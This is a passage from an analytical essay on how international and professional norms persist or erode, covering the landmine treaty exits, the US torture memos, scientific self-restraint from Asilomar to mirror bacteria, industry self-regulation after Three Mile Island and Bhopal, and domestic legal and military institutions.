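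Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a country gives notice, but a country that is at war at that point remains a member until the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty. The treaty has no provision for this, and the other members rejected the suspension at their meeting that December. Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, including some that drones can drop. The wartime rule probably also encouraged the other five to leave early, because a government that gave notice only after being invaded could not leave during the war.

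The remaining members expressed "regret" at the exits, a response that New Zealand and four Latin American countries considered too weak. No other country had left by late November 2026. Lebanon joined in May 2026, during an armed conflict, and Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) presents this as an example to others. But Lebanon says it has never produced or exported mines, and it has a great many to clear that others laid. It had less to give up than Finland or Poland, which had each destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty and now plan to make new ones.

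### Torture by legal memorandum

By 2001 the United States had formally accepted the ban on torture about as fully as a country can. It had helped draft the UN Convention against Torture, ratified it in 1994 and made torture a felony. The army's interrogation manual also forbade torture. In 1999 the government told a UN committee that no exceptional circumstances could justify it.

Between August 2002 and September 2003, lawyers in the Justice and Defense Departments wrote secret opinions that became known as the torture memos. They argued that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the war in Afghanistan and that the president could set aside the laws against torture. They also defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was comparable to that of organ failure or death. Koh wrote that this definition would have cleared Saddam Hussein of torture.

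The CIA held at least 119 prisoners in secret between late 2001 and early 2009. CIA and military interrogators kept some detainees awake for more than 100 hours, locked some in coffin-sized boxes and forced others to inhale water. One prisoner froze to death on a cold floor, according to the USC Center on Public Diplomacy's *The Coming Arab Backlash*. About forty foreign governments actively participated in the programme.

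Schmidt and Sikkink argue in *Breaking the Ban?* (2019) that the memos were meant to protect officials from prosecution. If so, the law still had some force, because officials wouldn't have needed protection from a law they could safely ignore. But the same respect for legal advice also made the torture possible. In 1992 the Coast Guard had brought a boatload of Haitians ashore because of a legal opinion, and ten years later legal opinions permitted interrogators to do what the law forbade.

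Several officials objected. Colin Powell, by then secretary of state, argued in January 2002 that refusing to apply the Geneva Conventions would reverse a century of American policy and put American soldiers at risk. Alberto Mora, the navy's chief civilian lawyer, learned that December of abuse at the Guantánamo Bay prison and told his superiors that it was unlawful and wrong. In January 2003 he threatened to put his objections in writing, and the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, suspended the harshest methods there. Senior military lawyers also protested, but Rumsfeld approved a new list of methods in April, based on a report whose final version Mora never saw.

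Jack Goldsmith took over the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003 and concluded that its opinions on torture were badly reasoned. He withdrew the main one in June 2004, just after it leaked. The office published a more moderate replacement, but in 2005 it secretly approved the CIA's methods again, and the abuse continued until late 2007.

Restoring the rule took more than a decade. In 2005 Congress banned cruel treatment of detainees and required the military to follow the army's interrogation manual, but the same law gave legal protection to officials who had carried out the earlier policy. President Obama extended the manual's limits to the CIA in January 2009, and Congress made that permanent in 2015. Nobody who designed the policy stood trial in the United States. Donald Trump promised in his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse. Schmidt and Sikkink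 note that he had not done so by 2019, largely because the military and his defense secretary resisted.

### Effects on other countries

Schmidt and Sikkink studied whether torture by the United States, the most powerful country in the world, had damaged the ban elsewhere. They read American diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks, counted treaty ratifications and compared yearly torture scores for 202 countries. No government left a torture treaty or praised American torture. China, Iran, Cuba and others accused the United States of hypocrisy, which at least implied that torture was wrong. The average torture score hardly changed after 2000.

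The forty countries that had worked closely with the CIA were an exception. Their torture scores were similar to other countries' before 2001, then worsened. Schmidt and Sikkink think that cooperation gave these governments a "green light". This is plausible, and there is some direct evidence for it, such as a Gambian politician who defended secret detentions by pointing to Guantánamo. But many of the forty may have cooperated because they faced armed groups of their own, and that threat could have led them to torture more anyway.

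European governments resisted partly because they feared their own courts. Britain began requiring the United States to request permission for intelligence flights, and Irish officials worried that letting a plane carrying prisoners refuel could put Ireland in breach of the torture convention. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence for kidnapping a man in Milan who was later tortured in Egypt. Fear of legal trouble at home is weak evidence of how strongly the officials themselves objected to torture.

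### Leaving openly and cheating in secret

The two cases give nearly opposite answers on concealment, one of the four tests from the first section.

| Test | Mine ban in the five countries | Torture ban in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer leaves | The treaty never had a strong one | Officials broke the rule once lawyers had removed the fear of prosecution |
| Breaking the rule seems to pay | Governments left | The CIA and parts of the military broke it |
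| Wrong or merely costly | Mostly costly | Officials disagreed |
| Hiding and denial | Neither | Both |

If denial is a sign that a norm still matters, the torture ban was stronger in 2003 than the mine ban is in Poland today. Ryder McKeown's theory of "norm regress" supports the same conclusion. *Norm regress* (McKeown, 2007) describes members of the Bush administration as revisionists who tried to make torture acceptable, rather than as ordinary violators. In a later article, McKeown compared their methods to those of the campaign against landmines. The campaigners had turned a security question into a humanitarian one, while the administration turned torture from a humanitarian question into a security one. In 2025 five governments also turned the mine ban back into a security question.

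But secrecy did damage that open withdrawal doesn't, because nobody outside a small circle could argue with the torture memos for almost two years. Estonia told its fellow treaty members what it was doing and why, and they had six months to argue. Still, torture remained a crime in the United States throughout, so Goldsmith and Congress had existing law to return to. A future Polish government that wanted to restore the mine ban would have to rejoin the treaty and destroy the new stocks. Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines* describes how members of Estonia's parliament have also begun to remove the national ban on transferring mines.

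### Whether norms die

McKeown thought that Americans had come to accept torture, and that if liberal states tortured again, the international norm might lose its legitimacy too. In *Death to Norms* (Duck of Minerva, 2012), a review of his article, Charli Carpenter objects that he relied too much on American public apathy, when other governments' reactions were the better measure. Schmidt and Sikkink's evidence on those reactions mostly counts against his fear of a wider collapse. His account fits American opinion better, since polls did move towards accepting torture. In *How Norms Die* (2014), Kutz also says the American norm may have died, though he considers whether it revived in 2009.

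*Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six cases to work out when a challenge destroys a norm and when it only narrows it. Both outcomes require the challengers to be stronger than the defenders. If they are, a precise norm in changing circumstances tends to die because nobody can reinterpret it to fit, while a vague norm in stable circumstances survives with a narrower meaning.

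This explains the form of the mine exits quite well. The treaty bans every anti-personnel mine and allows no reservations, so Finland couldn't claim that its mines were a special case and had to comply or leave. The theory works less well for torture. The rule that nothing can justify torture is very precise, yet American lawyers reinterpreted it, mostly by focusing on the vaguer question of how much pain counts as severe. The challengers weren't clearly stronger worldwide in either case, which may be why both norms persist.

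Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that norms almost never die, because they belong to larger structures of law and belief that help them recover even from frequent violations. A norm that seems dead has usually been modified or replaced, or has become obsolete, and they count the torture ban among the norms wrongly pronounced dead. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, adds that violations can even help develop a norm through the way international institutions respond. One example might be the European Court of Human Rights' 2012 ruling that a CIA team's treatment of Khaled El-Masri at Skopje airport amounted to torture.

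They are probably right that the torture ban survived. But they define a norm's death as ceasing "to exist in any form", which almost guarantees that it will be rare. By that definition, a norm can survive while a particular government lays mines, and someone who depends on the rule for protection needs to know whether that government will keep it next year.

### A rule for safe countries

The five countries joined the mine ban between 2003 and 2012, when most European governments thought a Russian invasion unlikely. Finland waited until near the end of that period because its defence plans relied on mines. All five left within four years of Russia's full-scale attack on Ukraine. Not one member of the Lithuanian parliament voted to keep the ban, which makes it hard to believe that the parliament had internalized a moral objection to mines. More likely, these governments sincerely supported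 a rule that required little sacrifice, but never strongly enough to outweigh a serious threat.

Most other members have not faced such a threat, so their good record doesn't show what they would do under one. Among those that have, Ukraine broke the treaty. Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new mines during their border conflict in 2025, and Cambodia denied it, which suggests that the rule still mattered to Cambodia's reputation. Norway also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. It hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and may be more attached to the ban than its neighbours. Its border with Russia is also short, remote and easier to defend without mines.

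If the danger from Russia recedes, the five governments will no longer have their stated reason for leaving the treaty, and they will have less reason to keep the mines they are now buying. Rejoining would then be good evidence that they had accepted the ban, at least for peacetime.

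## Scientists and companies that adopted safety rules of their own

Some of the objections to the torture memos came from military lawyers, whose profession had taught them to take the Geneva Conventions seriously. A profession can also write its own rules before any government asks, and companies sometimes do so after an accident turns the public against their whole industry. The rules imposed on Germany and Japan had an enforcer from the start, whereas these professions and companies usually restrained themselves first, and the rules that worked best soon gained an enforcer.

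### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues joined genes from different organisms, making what biologists call recombinant DNA, and copied them inside bacteria. Nobody knew whether these bacteria could make people ill. In July 1974 Paul Berg, David Baltimore and nine other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

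The request was credible because it came from people who wanted to do this research. Paul Berg, who led the group, had already postponed his own experiment with a monkey tumour virus. Researchers seem to have respected the pause for the seven months until an international meeting at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe the meeting in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA*.

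About 140 people, mostly biologists, attended the meeting. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and a few experiments would remain off limits. The scientists acted out of self-interest as well as conscience. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that they could be liable for injuries, and many feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they didn't write their own.

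The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976, and anyone who broke them risked losing NIH funding. A few people broke them. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA the NIH hadn't yet certified. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the public learned of it only months later. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and he lost federal grants.

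The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s they exempted most experiments. The scientists had asked for restraint until they knew more about the danger, and the evidence turned out to be reassuring, so this was different from the collapse of the mine ban in Poland. Scientists still had to submit risky experiments to a safety committee.

Asilomar's wider legacy remains controversial, as the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* notes. One complaint is that the organisers focused on laboratory accidents and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

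### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Soviet scientists attended the Asilomar meeting while their government was building a secret programme to apply the same science to weapons. In 1972 the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing such weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, one of the country's leading molecular biologists, helped persuade its leaders that genetics could produce better biological weapons. Much of the work took place in supposedly civilian institutes under an organisation called Biopreparat. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, including thousands of scientists.

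Secrecy made it harder for the profession to police its members. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and those who knew more could not discuss it with foreign colleagues who might have objected. Secrecy also made their excuses harder to disprove. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the United States had a secret programme too, until he visited American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one. He had reason to present himself well after moving to America, but other veterans of the Soviet programme have given the same justification.

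Because the orders came from the state, a scientist could think of the work as patriotic duty. The work also brought better pay and equipment, and refusing it could end a career. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, had to defect to Britain in 1989 to escape it. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after he defected.

Other doubters might have reported their concerns to an inspector, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government falsely blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Think Global Health notes that South Africa also pursued biological weapons in secret in the 1980s.

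This case suggests that professional norms offer little protection when the state itself breaks the rule. Soviet biologists may have had scruples, but the state gave them little opportunity to act on them.

### Editing human embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The twins could pass the changes on to their children. The announcement shocked other scientists. An international summit in 2015 had called such a step irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Several American scientists had known or suspected what he was planning. Some advised him against it, but none stopped him or told the public.

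A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. In March of that year, a group of scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on creating genetically modified children. Others preferred to set conditions under which doctors might one day go ahead, so scientists agreed much more about He Jiankui's conduct than about what the permanent rule should be.

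The objection to gene-edited babies has always been partly about safety, and that part is weakening. CRISPR-Cas9, the tool He Jiankui used, cuts both strands of DNA and can cause large unintended changes in embryos, including the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes one letter of DNA at a time. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) reports that two new studies used base editing on human embryos with unprecedented precision, though serious obstacles remain. The reproductive biologist Amander Clark, who had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier, told Hunt that the work made it a possibility again.

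Companies now openly question the ban on gene-edited babies. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe for making healthy babies* (2026) describes Origin Genomics in New York, which tests its gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Its chief executive, Cathy Tie, says it may be time to reconsider the ban, because editing could spare future generations diseases such as Huntington's. At least one other American startup, Preventive, has similar aims.

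He Jiankui worked in secret, and the public learned what he had done only after two babies had been born. Tie showed reporters around her laboratory, though she asked them not to reveal its location. Her openness gives opponents more chance to respond, but she is also trying to change the rule rather than evade it. She can't lawfully use edited embryos to make babies in the United States, and Hunt counts 70 countries whose laws reflect the view that this is too dangerous. Those laws may matter more than scientists' disapproval if the technique becomes safe, since many researchers would then lose their main reason to object.

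### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not affect it. They couldn't rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

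The 38 authors included researchers who had once hoped to build mirror bacteria. They recommended that nobody create the bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, and that funders not support attempts to do so. They proposed no new restrictions on individual mirror molecules, which have medical uses. Chemists can make these molecules without mirror bacteria, so forgoing the bacteria means giving up very little.

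A 2025 article in Think Global Health said that, as far as its authors' team knew, all research aimed at creating mirror life had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers had signed an appeal against creating it after another meeting at Asilomar that February. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* likewise found no group known to be building mirror organisms in 2026, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) says that some laboratories have stated the goal of constructing a mirror cell, though this may refer to laboratories that have since given it up.

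Governments have begun to follow. The American policy of 20 July 2026 bars federal money for creating mirror organisms, though this ban appears only in footnotes. Under *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money must also report dangerous research funded by others. According to the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would need new legislation. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gave mid-November as the policy's starting date.

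Other measures are weaker. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium, but Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. No binding global ban exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests that a code of conduct and voluntary commitments could prepare the way for stronger government action.

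Scientists disagree on two points that could cause trouble later. The first is how early to stop. Some want to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, because it would be a useful tool, while others think this would come too close to a living cell. The second is how dangerous the work is, and scientists who doubt the danger have less reason to hold back. The biochemist David Perrin, for example, told BBC Science Focus that the evidence for immune evasion isn't strong and that several common antibiotics should still work.

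Like the governments that banned gas shells in 1899, biologists are giving up something they don't yet have and see little use for. According to the 2024 warning, mirror life was at least a decade away. But The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says researchers in Minnesota reported this year that they had assembled an ordinary synthetic cell that could grow and divide for a few generations. It adds that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create mirror life. The biologists' restraint will face a better test once someone can build the organism.

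### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Later that year, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that another accident at any plant could close all the others. INPO sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to examine each plant. It grades the plant and discusses the results privately with the industry's chief executives, so a manager whose plant does badly is embarrassed in front of people whose opinion matters to him.

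The utilities also have money at stake. They share insurance through a mutual company, which can charge a plant higher premiums if INPO grades it poorly. Federal law also makes every reactor owner contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up these pressures with its power to shut a plant.

INPO normally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox say in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it twice gave the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. The best-known failure of peer pressure was at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but managers did too little until the Commission closed it in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and the company's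 top executives soon left.

The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He may be right, but the Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to know how much INPO achieved by itself.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had six codes covering more than 100 management practices, such as reducing waste and preparing for emergencies.

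The codes did not require any specific reduction in pollution. Companies assessed themselves and reported their progress to the association, which did not require outside checks. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox studied the programme, the association had not expelled any member for breaking the codes.

King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked, using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

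King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the inverse of the smallest spill that a company must report, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so each pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

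Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and in the main models they improved more slowly afterwards. A stricter model compared each company only with itself, so its estimate of membership's effect came only from companies that joined or left after 1990. In that model, the difference between members and non-members was not statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore have good evidence that membership didn't speed up improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed it down.

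The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and they fell faster after 1990. But the faster decline came from companies outside the programme. Perhaps membership shielded companies from criticism and campaigners put pressure on the others instead. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse at the start and left them with less real pollution to cut. The study didn't cover accidents or workers' injuries, where the programme may have done better.

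By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says his research with Lenox helped improve the programme. He argues that effective schemes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups, and on impartial checks.

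### Why some rules held better than others

| Rule | Who could punish a violator | How someone could avoid the rule | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The main public funder | Work for a private company | A short delay, then precautions |
| Soviet biological weapons | Nobody outside the state | The state itself ordered violations | A scientist's career |
| Embryo editing | Courts and regulators in many countries | Find a country with looser laws | Rising as the technique improves |
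| Mirror bacteria | Public funders | Find private money | Very low |
| Nuclear safety | Insurers and the regulator | Give up the plant | High |
| Responsible Care | A reluctant trade association | Stay out, or join and do little | High for dirty companies |

A shared reputation explains why companies adopt such rules better than why they follow them. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts as a whole. The public distrusted both nuclear utilities and chemical companies in this way, but only the utilities built a system that could hurt a member that fell behind. A chemical company could benefit from the industry's better reputation while others paid for it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats this free riding as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation.

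INPO also had easier conditions than Responsible Care. It had fewer members, and because regulation reduced competition among them, a utility that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less. Chemical companies lacked this protection. Peer review worked in nuclear power partly because insurers and a regulator imposed consequences for bad results. Without them, the same inspections might have achieved little more than Responsible Care did.

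Scientists held back most readily when they had little to lose by it. The pause on recombinant DNA research was short and included a way to resume the work, and mirror bacteria would have few benefits that chemists can't get more safely. Neither case shows that biologists would give up something valuable for decades. Embryo editing comes closer to testing this, because parents who carry a serious disease may want it badly and companies hope to sell it to them.

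Control of funding restrains researchers only while they depend on the funder. The NIH rules did not bind private companies in the 1970s, although the new biotechnology companies generally said they followed them. Those companies needed NIH-trained scientists and had seen the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halt some experiments at Harvard. A wealthy backer of mirror bacteria might not need public money or goodwill.

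Scientists who object to their employer's work also need a safe way to complain or leave. An American biologist who disliked a project could usually change laboratories or complain to a safety committee. Pasechnik could do neither safely, and the colleagues who stayed behind kept working for a programme their government denied having.

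## How law, bureaucracy and military doctrine keep a rule in force

The scientists and companies that best kept to their safety rules usually depended on a funder, insurer, regulator or other body that could punish them. Few outsiders can punish a government. For a government to keep following an international rule after foreign pressure ends, its own officials, judges and soldiers have to make breaking the rule difficult or damaging, which raises D in the inequality from the first section. Domestic institutionalization does this by writing the commitment into national law, official routines, budgets, training and military doctrine.

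### From a signature to a routine

A treaty promise usually starts in a foreign ministry, and most of the people who could break it have never read it. Crowley-Vigneau reviews research that separates putting a norm into effect (implementation) from following it (compliance). Some of that research found that making an agreement legally binding does not by itself improve compliance. The steps after ratification therefore matter at least as much as ratification itself, and each gives different people a reason or a means to object.

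| Step | What becomes costlier for a violator | Who could lower the cost again |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | The government openly breaks a promise that parliament approved | The government, sometimes with parliament's consent |
| Criminal and export law | Officials, soldiers and exporters risk prison | Parliament |
| An office responsible for compliance | Someone inside the government objects early and in writing | The minister who controls its staff |
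| Budgets and procurement | The forbidden weapon isn't there and takes years to acquire | The defence ministry and parliament |
| Training and manuals | Soldiers have to do what they have learned not to do | The armed forces, over several years |
| Courts | A judge may stop the policy | New judges, or a constitutional amendment |
| Careers | Senior people would have to disown their own past work | Whoever makes appointments |

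Countries often don't take all the legal steps a treaty requires. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges every member to make the banned activities a crime under its own law. Around 2020, by the OPCW's count, roughly a fifth of members had no such law and another fifth had only partial ones. Most of these countries have never had chemical weapons, so the gap is weak evidence of their intentions. But a smuggler or a terrorist group could buy ingredients for the weapons there without committing a specific crime.

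Cortell and Davis (2000) complained in *Understanding the Domestic Impact of International Norms* that scholars had paid too little attention to measuring a norm's "salience", its standing inside a particular country. They suggested looking at political debate, national institutions and policy. A norm has low salience if it appears only in speeches, more once officials have procedures for applying it, and more still when politicians feel they must justify departing from it. These signs can conflict, because a government can create an office to please foreigners or voters and then ignore it.

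### Orders, treaties and criminal law

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and confine itself to defensive research. The decision was fairly easy, since his advisers doubted that the weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal. No treaty required it, and a later president could have cancelled the policy with another order. But the army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, so a successor would have needed money, staff and time to start again. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but Congress did not make developing or possessing biological weapons a crime until 1990.

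In 1975 a Senate committee learned that a CIA official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, which Nixon's policy required the agency to destroy. Richard Helms, who directed the CIA when Nixon issued the order, testified that he had told his staff to get rid of it, but nobody could produce a written instruction. The CIA had no routine for carrying out the president's decision, so one employee could ignore it for five years.

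The Senate held up the Geneva Protocol because the Nixon administration insisted that the treaty did not cover tear gas or herbicides. To get the treaty approved, President Ford issued an order in April 1975 giving up the first use of riot-control agents, including tear gas, in war, except to save lives in defensive situations such as controlling rioting prisoners or rescuing downed aircrew. Even in those situations, the armed forces need the president's approval in advance.

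Until 1997, a president could have revoked Ford's order without Congress. That year the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that no president alter or eliminate the order. In February 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that American troops could shoot people in situations where they were not allowed to use tear gas. His complaint is good evidence that the rule constrained him. But the Senate's condition also made the order's exceptions last, including some that other countries think the Convention forbids.

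West Germany's 1954 pledge not to make chemical weapons did little to control what German companies built abroad. In the 1980s German firms supplied equipment for Iraq's poison gas plants. In January 1989 the *New York Times* reported that another company, Imhausen-Chemie, had helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government first said it had no proof, then had to admit that its intelligence service had been sending warnings for years. In June 1990 a court sentenced the company's former head to five years in prison.

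That November a new law made it a crime for Germans to help anyone develop or make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, even abroad. The government also began to require exporters of sensitive goods to name a board member personally responsible for following the rules. Germany set up a separate export office and gave customs investigators more powers in 1992, after Iraq had fired missiles at Israel and Israelis had sheltered from a possible attack with gas that German firms had helped produce.

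Before these reforms, an exporter could leave the paperwork to a junior employee and claim ignorance. Afterwards, a particular director risked his career, and perhaps prison. This changed the behaviour of people who might have had no view about chemical weapons. But the reforms came only after a foreign newspaper's reporting and an international scandal, 35 years after Adenauer's promise.

### A legal office in Japan and a court in Germany

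Japan's Supreme Court has avoided ruling on whether the Self-Defense Forces are constitutional, so interpreting Article 9 fell largely to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, a small office of career officials that checks government bills before the cabinet adopts them. The bureau's opinions are not binding, but ministers repeated them in the Diet for decades, and the opposition could hold ministers to those statements.

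These opinions shaped which weapons Japan bought and where it sent troops. The Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese research institute, explains that the "minimum necessary for self-defense" excluded long-range missiles, strategic bombers and assault aircraft carriers. This standard also kept Japanese forces away from anything that looked like taking part in another country's use of force. In *Interpretation of the Pacifist Article of the Constitution*, the legal scholar Yamamoto (2016) asks whether the Bureau's interpretation had become a new source of constitutional law.

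Career paths in the Bureau also protected the interpretation. The Bureau usually promoted its deputy director to the top post, and The Japan Times (2013) noted that all the previous directors had risen through its ranks and agreed that Article 9 ruled out collective self-defence. A director who changed the interpretation would have had to say that he and his mentors had misled the Diet for years. The Democratic Party of Japan, which governed from 2009 to 2012, wanted elected ministers rather than officials to explain the constitution in the Diet, but The Japan Times reports that it soon gave up and brought the Bureau's director back.

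In August 2013 Abe Shinzō, the prime minister, gave the post to Komatsu Ichirō, the ambassador to France, who favoured changing the interpretation. The outgoing director reportedly opposed the change (The Japan Times). Komatsu fell ill and left in May 2014, and a career official from the Bureau succeeded him. On 1 July the cabinet adopted the new interpretation. The Mainichi Shimbun later reported that the Bureau had received the final text only the day before, raised no objection, and kept no record of its internal discussions. Since a career official was in charge by then, Komatsu's legal opinion probably mattered less than what the staff had learned from his appointment about opposing the prime minister.

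The old interpretation still made the change harder. Nakatani Gen, a senior LDP politician, said in 2013 that he had told people as a minister that Japan could not exercise the right of collective self-defence, so he could not now say that it could. He wanted to amend the constitution first rather than "deceive" people with "interpretation techniques", according to The Japan Times (2015). By 2015 he was defence minister and had to defend the bills that put the new interpretation into law. That June, three constitutional scholars, including one the LDP had invited, told a Diet commission that the bills were unconstitutional. The bills passed anyway, but they allowed collective self-defence only when an attack on a close partner threatened Japan's survival.

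In Germany, judges decided when forces could be sent abroad, a question Japan left to officials. After the Cold War, Kohl's government sent ships to the Adriatic, aircrews to help enforce a no-fly zone over Bosnia, and soldiers to Somalia. The opposition Social Democrats sued, as did Kohl's coalition partners, the Free Democrats, who wanted a clear ruling. On 12 July 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court held that Germany could take part in such missions through organisations like the UN and NATO, but that the government must get approval from the Bundestag, the federal parliament, before sending armed forces into action. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must ask promptly and bring the troops home if the Bundestag refuses.

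The ruling therefore relaxed the rule about where German soldiers could fight and tightened the procedure for sending them. The procedure makes sending troops politically harder. In November 2001 Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had to combine the vote on sending troops to join the American campaign that followed the September 11 attacks with a vote of confidence in his government, and he won with two votes more than he needed. In 2008 the court ruled that Schröder's government should also have asked the Bundestag before German crews joined surveillance flights over Turkey in 2003.

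The effect of the Bundestag's vote is hard to judge. The Bundestag has approved practically every mission a government has proposed, so the vote may change little. But governments don't propose missions they expect to lose, and they write limits on troop numbers, territory and duration into each request to win support. At the least, a chancellor can't send soldiers to war without risking his coalition's unity.

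The two systems differ most in how a government could escape them. Abe weakened the Bureau's resistance with one unusual appointment, although he still needed the Diet to pass new laws. A German government that wanted to stop asking the Bundestag for approval would have to persuade the court to reverse itself or win two-thirds majorities in both chambers for a constitutional amendment. Legal advisers who depend on the government for promotion are much easier to replace or pressure than judges, and the torture memos also came from an office of such advisers.

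### What the armed forces are trained to do

Military habits can matter more than the law when a war starts. Between the world wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and poison gas had particularly bad reputations. At the start of the Second World War, the governments involved said they wanted to limit all three. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, compares what Britain and Germany then did and attributes the differences to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight.

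*Which norms matter?*, a later article by Legro (1997), also rates the international rules themselves by how precise each one was, how long it had lasted and how widely governments accepted it. Contrary to what these ratings would predict, the strongest rule did not produce the most restraint.

| Type of warfare | International rule in 1939 | Military culture | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Strong: a precise agreement with wide support | The German navy prepared to attack trade, the British navy to fight other warships | Germany abandoned the rules within months, and Britain began to do so in 1940 |
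| Bombing of cities | Weak: no treaty in force | The British air force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German one mostly supported the army | Britain began strategic bombing of Germany in May 1940, and both sides bombed cities later that year |
| Poison gas | In between: a treaty with many reservations | Both armies disliked gas and prepared poorly for it | Neither side used it against the other |

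If a weapon suits the way a service wants to fight, Legro expects its officers to blame the enemy for an incident involving that weapon and argue for escalation. If it doesn't, he expects them to suppress the news, accept that the incident was an accident whatever the evidence, and reject proposals to use it for propaganda.

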